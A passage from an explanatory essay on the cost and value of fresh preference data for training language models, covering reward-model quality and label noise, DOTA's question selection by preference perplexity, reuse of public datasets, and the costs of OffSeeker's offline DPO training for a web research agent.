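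A better reward model can improve the learner even when the responses are no fresher. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with an older, weaker reward model, their three learners scored 1.2 to 2.2 points lower on open-ended tests than with the Skywork model, even with carefully selected questions.

Cheap labels also tend to contain more errors. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in their datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They call the datasets extremely robust to noise, but a reward model that would have reached 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that is right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

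Noise also made the reward models less confident, moving their predicted preferences towards 50% and so bringing the scores of the two responses in a pair closer together. Razin and colleagues' argument about variance implies that a learner trained with such a reward model would probably improve more slowly. Shen and colleagues did not train any policies, so they could not have observed any such slowdown.

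### Choosing which questions the learner should answer

When fresh responses are the main expense, developers can save money by generating them only for the most useful prompts. It is hard to know which prompts those are before the learner has answered them. Zhang and colleagues' method, DOTA, estimates it from similar questions:

1. The learner answers a random 3% of the questions. DOTA uses the results to adjust a model that represents each question as a vector, so that questions leading to similar response pairs have similar vectors.
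2. DOTA sorts all the questions into groups by their vectors. The anticipated number of groups for Anthropic's dialogues was 125.
3. The learner answers a few questions from one group, and a reward model labels the responses.
4. DOTA scores the group by how strongly the learner favours the rejected responses, then picks the next group. It prefers groups with high scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.
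5. Once the learner has answered 30% of the questions, it trains on the resulting pairs. The updated learner then begins another round.

The score of a single pair is

$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

where PFP stands for preference perplexity. It is high when the learner is much more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with Anthropic's dialogues as the source of questions. The unit of computing is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

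| Questions answered | Pairs used for training | Computing | Nine tests with fixed answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | All of them | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | All of them | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| All | The 30% with the highest PFP | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| All | All of them | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |

DOTA matched the results of training on all the data with less than a third of the computing, and the results for the two Qwen models were similar. All four methods used the learner's own fresh responses, so resemblance to the learner's current behaviour can't explain why some sets of pairs were much more useful than others. A fresh comparison is therefore not always worth using, and it helps if it also corrects something the learner currently gets wrong.

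The theory behind the score is weaker than the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs with a high PFP produce larger DPO updates. But when the learner is close to its reference policy, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the size of the update depends on how quickly the log-probabilities change with the learner's parameters. The difference between the log-probabilities doesn't determine how quickly they change, so two equally likely responses can still produce a large update.

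Response length may also help explain why the score works. PFP has no correction for length, so it tends to be high when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. DOTA may therefore favour pairs that teach the learner to write longer responses. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the advantage over random selection also appeared on tests with fixed answers, including a gain of more than six points in school mathematics.

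DOTA keeps the responses fresh and reduces their number, but it doesn't make the reward model any more current. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with AI judges. It might save more with human judges, because avoiding an unhelpful question would also save a person's time.

### Reusing slightly old responses

The cheapest option is to keep using a batch for a while after the learner has changed. The responses and judgements will both be slightly out of date, by an amount the developer controls. This requires no new labels or responses, although the learner may need more updates to reach the same result.

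DOTA itself has the learner write all its responses for a round before training on any of them, so by the end of each of the three rounds the learner is training on responses that an earlier version of it wrote up to a third of the run ago. If the developer wants to use a batch for longer, reweighting the old labels towards the learner's current behaviour may preserve some of their value, but only where the batch contains responses like those the learner now writes.

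### Sharing public datasets between models

A public dataset of response pairs is on-policy for at most a few models, and those models soon change. For any other model trained directly on the pairs, their relevance is uncertain, so results from one learner are a poor guide to how useful the dataset will be for another. UltraFeedback, for example, had very different effects on Zephyr and Llama-3.

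Developers can avoid part of this problem by fitting a reward model to the public pairs and using it to label responses that each learner writes itself. The Skywork reward model learned from pairs by many different authors, then labelled fresh responses from one Llama model and two Qwen models. With DOTA's selection, the three learners gained 4.6 to 8.3 points on the tests with fixed answers. Hou and colleagues similarly found that reward models fitted to GLM solutions could usually pick out good answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Knowledge of what makes an answer good seems to transfer between learners better than a particular pair of answers does.

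A reward model may not transfer completely to a learner from a different line of models. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked worse when the two came from different lines. Zhang and colleagues used a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, and their Qwen learners still improved a great deal. But they did not test an equally good reward model built on Qwen, which might have worked even better.

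This suggests that dataset publishers should include what others need to produce fresh comparisons, such as the prompts, the instructions to the judges and a trained reward model, which go out of date more slowly than the responses. Shen and colleagues also recommend reporting how much more the full dataset improves a reward model than 10% to 25% of it does. This would help people avoid paying for computing time to train on data that adds nothing, though it would be more informative to report the effect on a trained policy as well.

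Heavy reuse of the same public data can make reward models appear to improve when they have not. Liu and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench and found that 16 shared the same base model, directly or indirectly, or used very similar training data. In a larger set of 31 open reward models, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on newer tests did not consistently improve. Another developer who trains on the same comparisons may only fit the same information more closely.

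### When fresh behaviour is expensive

The case for reusing preference data is strongest for agents that research questions on the web, because each fresh comparison requires two complete attempts. An attempt may take dozens of steps and uses search services that charge for access. By comparison, a language model can write two short answers in seconds.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, measured the money and time needed to keep such an agent's data fresh. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. At each step, the agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 graphics processors.

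The search fees were probably smaller than the cost of the processors. The run occupied the processors for 17 to 25 hours in total, which comes to between $2,100 and $3,200 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Bursts of searches could also hit limits set by outside services, making attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues' alternative, OffSeeker, avoids new attempts during training. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 33,000 successful research attempts. The resulting agent then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total, and trained the agent on these comparisons with DPO.

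DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Zhou and colleagues call this offline training, and the data did stay fixed, but the comparisons were between the learner's own attempts, so they were highly relevant when training began. The experiment therefore shows that one batch of relevant comparisons can be useful without being refreshed. Zhou and colleagues did not test other agents' attempts in the DPO stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have worked as well.

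Zhou and colleagues put the search fees for training at zero, which leaves out the cost of collecting the data. Four comparisons require four attempts, so 21,000 comparisons required at least 21,000 attempts, about two fifths of the 51,200 in the GRPO run. The saving is larger for anyone who trains more than once, because they can reuse the same comparisons to try many settings. Zhou and colleagues have also released the comparisons, though they would no longer be on-policy for another agent.

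How much performance this approach gives up is uncertain. OffSeeker did better than WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of the six benchmarks and worse on the other three. Its largest deficit was on a Chinese browsing test, where it scored 26.6 and WebExplorer-8B scored 31.8. The two agents learned from different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on fresh attempts.

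Results before and after online training are more informative. Among the agents that Zhou and colleagues list, WebSailor-V2, with 30 billion parameters, gained between 7 and 16 points on four benchmarks from online reinforcement learning. DeepDive-9B gained 3 points on one benchmark and less than a point on another, and lost slightly on a third. Fresh attempts can thus improve an agent far more than DPO improved OffSeeker, or hardly at all, so deciding whether to collect them requires an estimate of their benefit as well as their price. One could estimate the benefit cheaply by collecting a second, smaller batch from the agent after DPO and comparing its effect with that of an equal number of unused pairs from the first batch.
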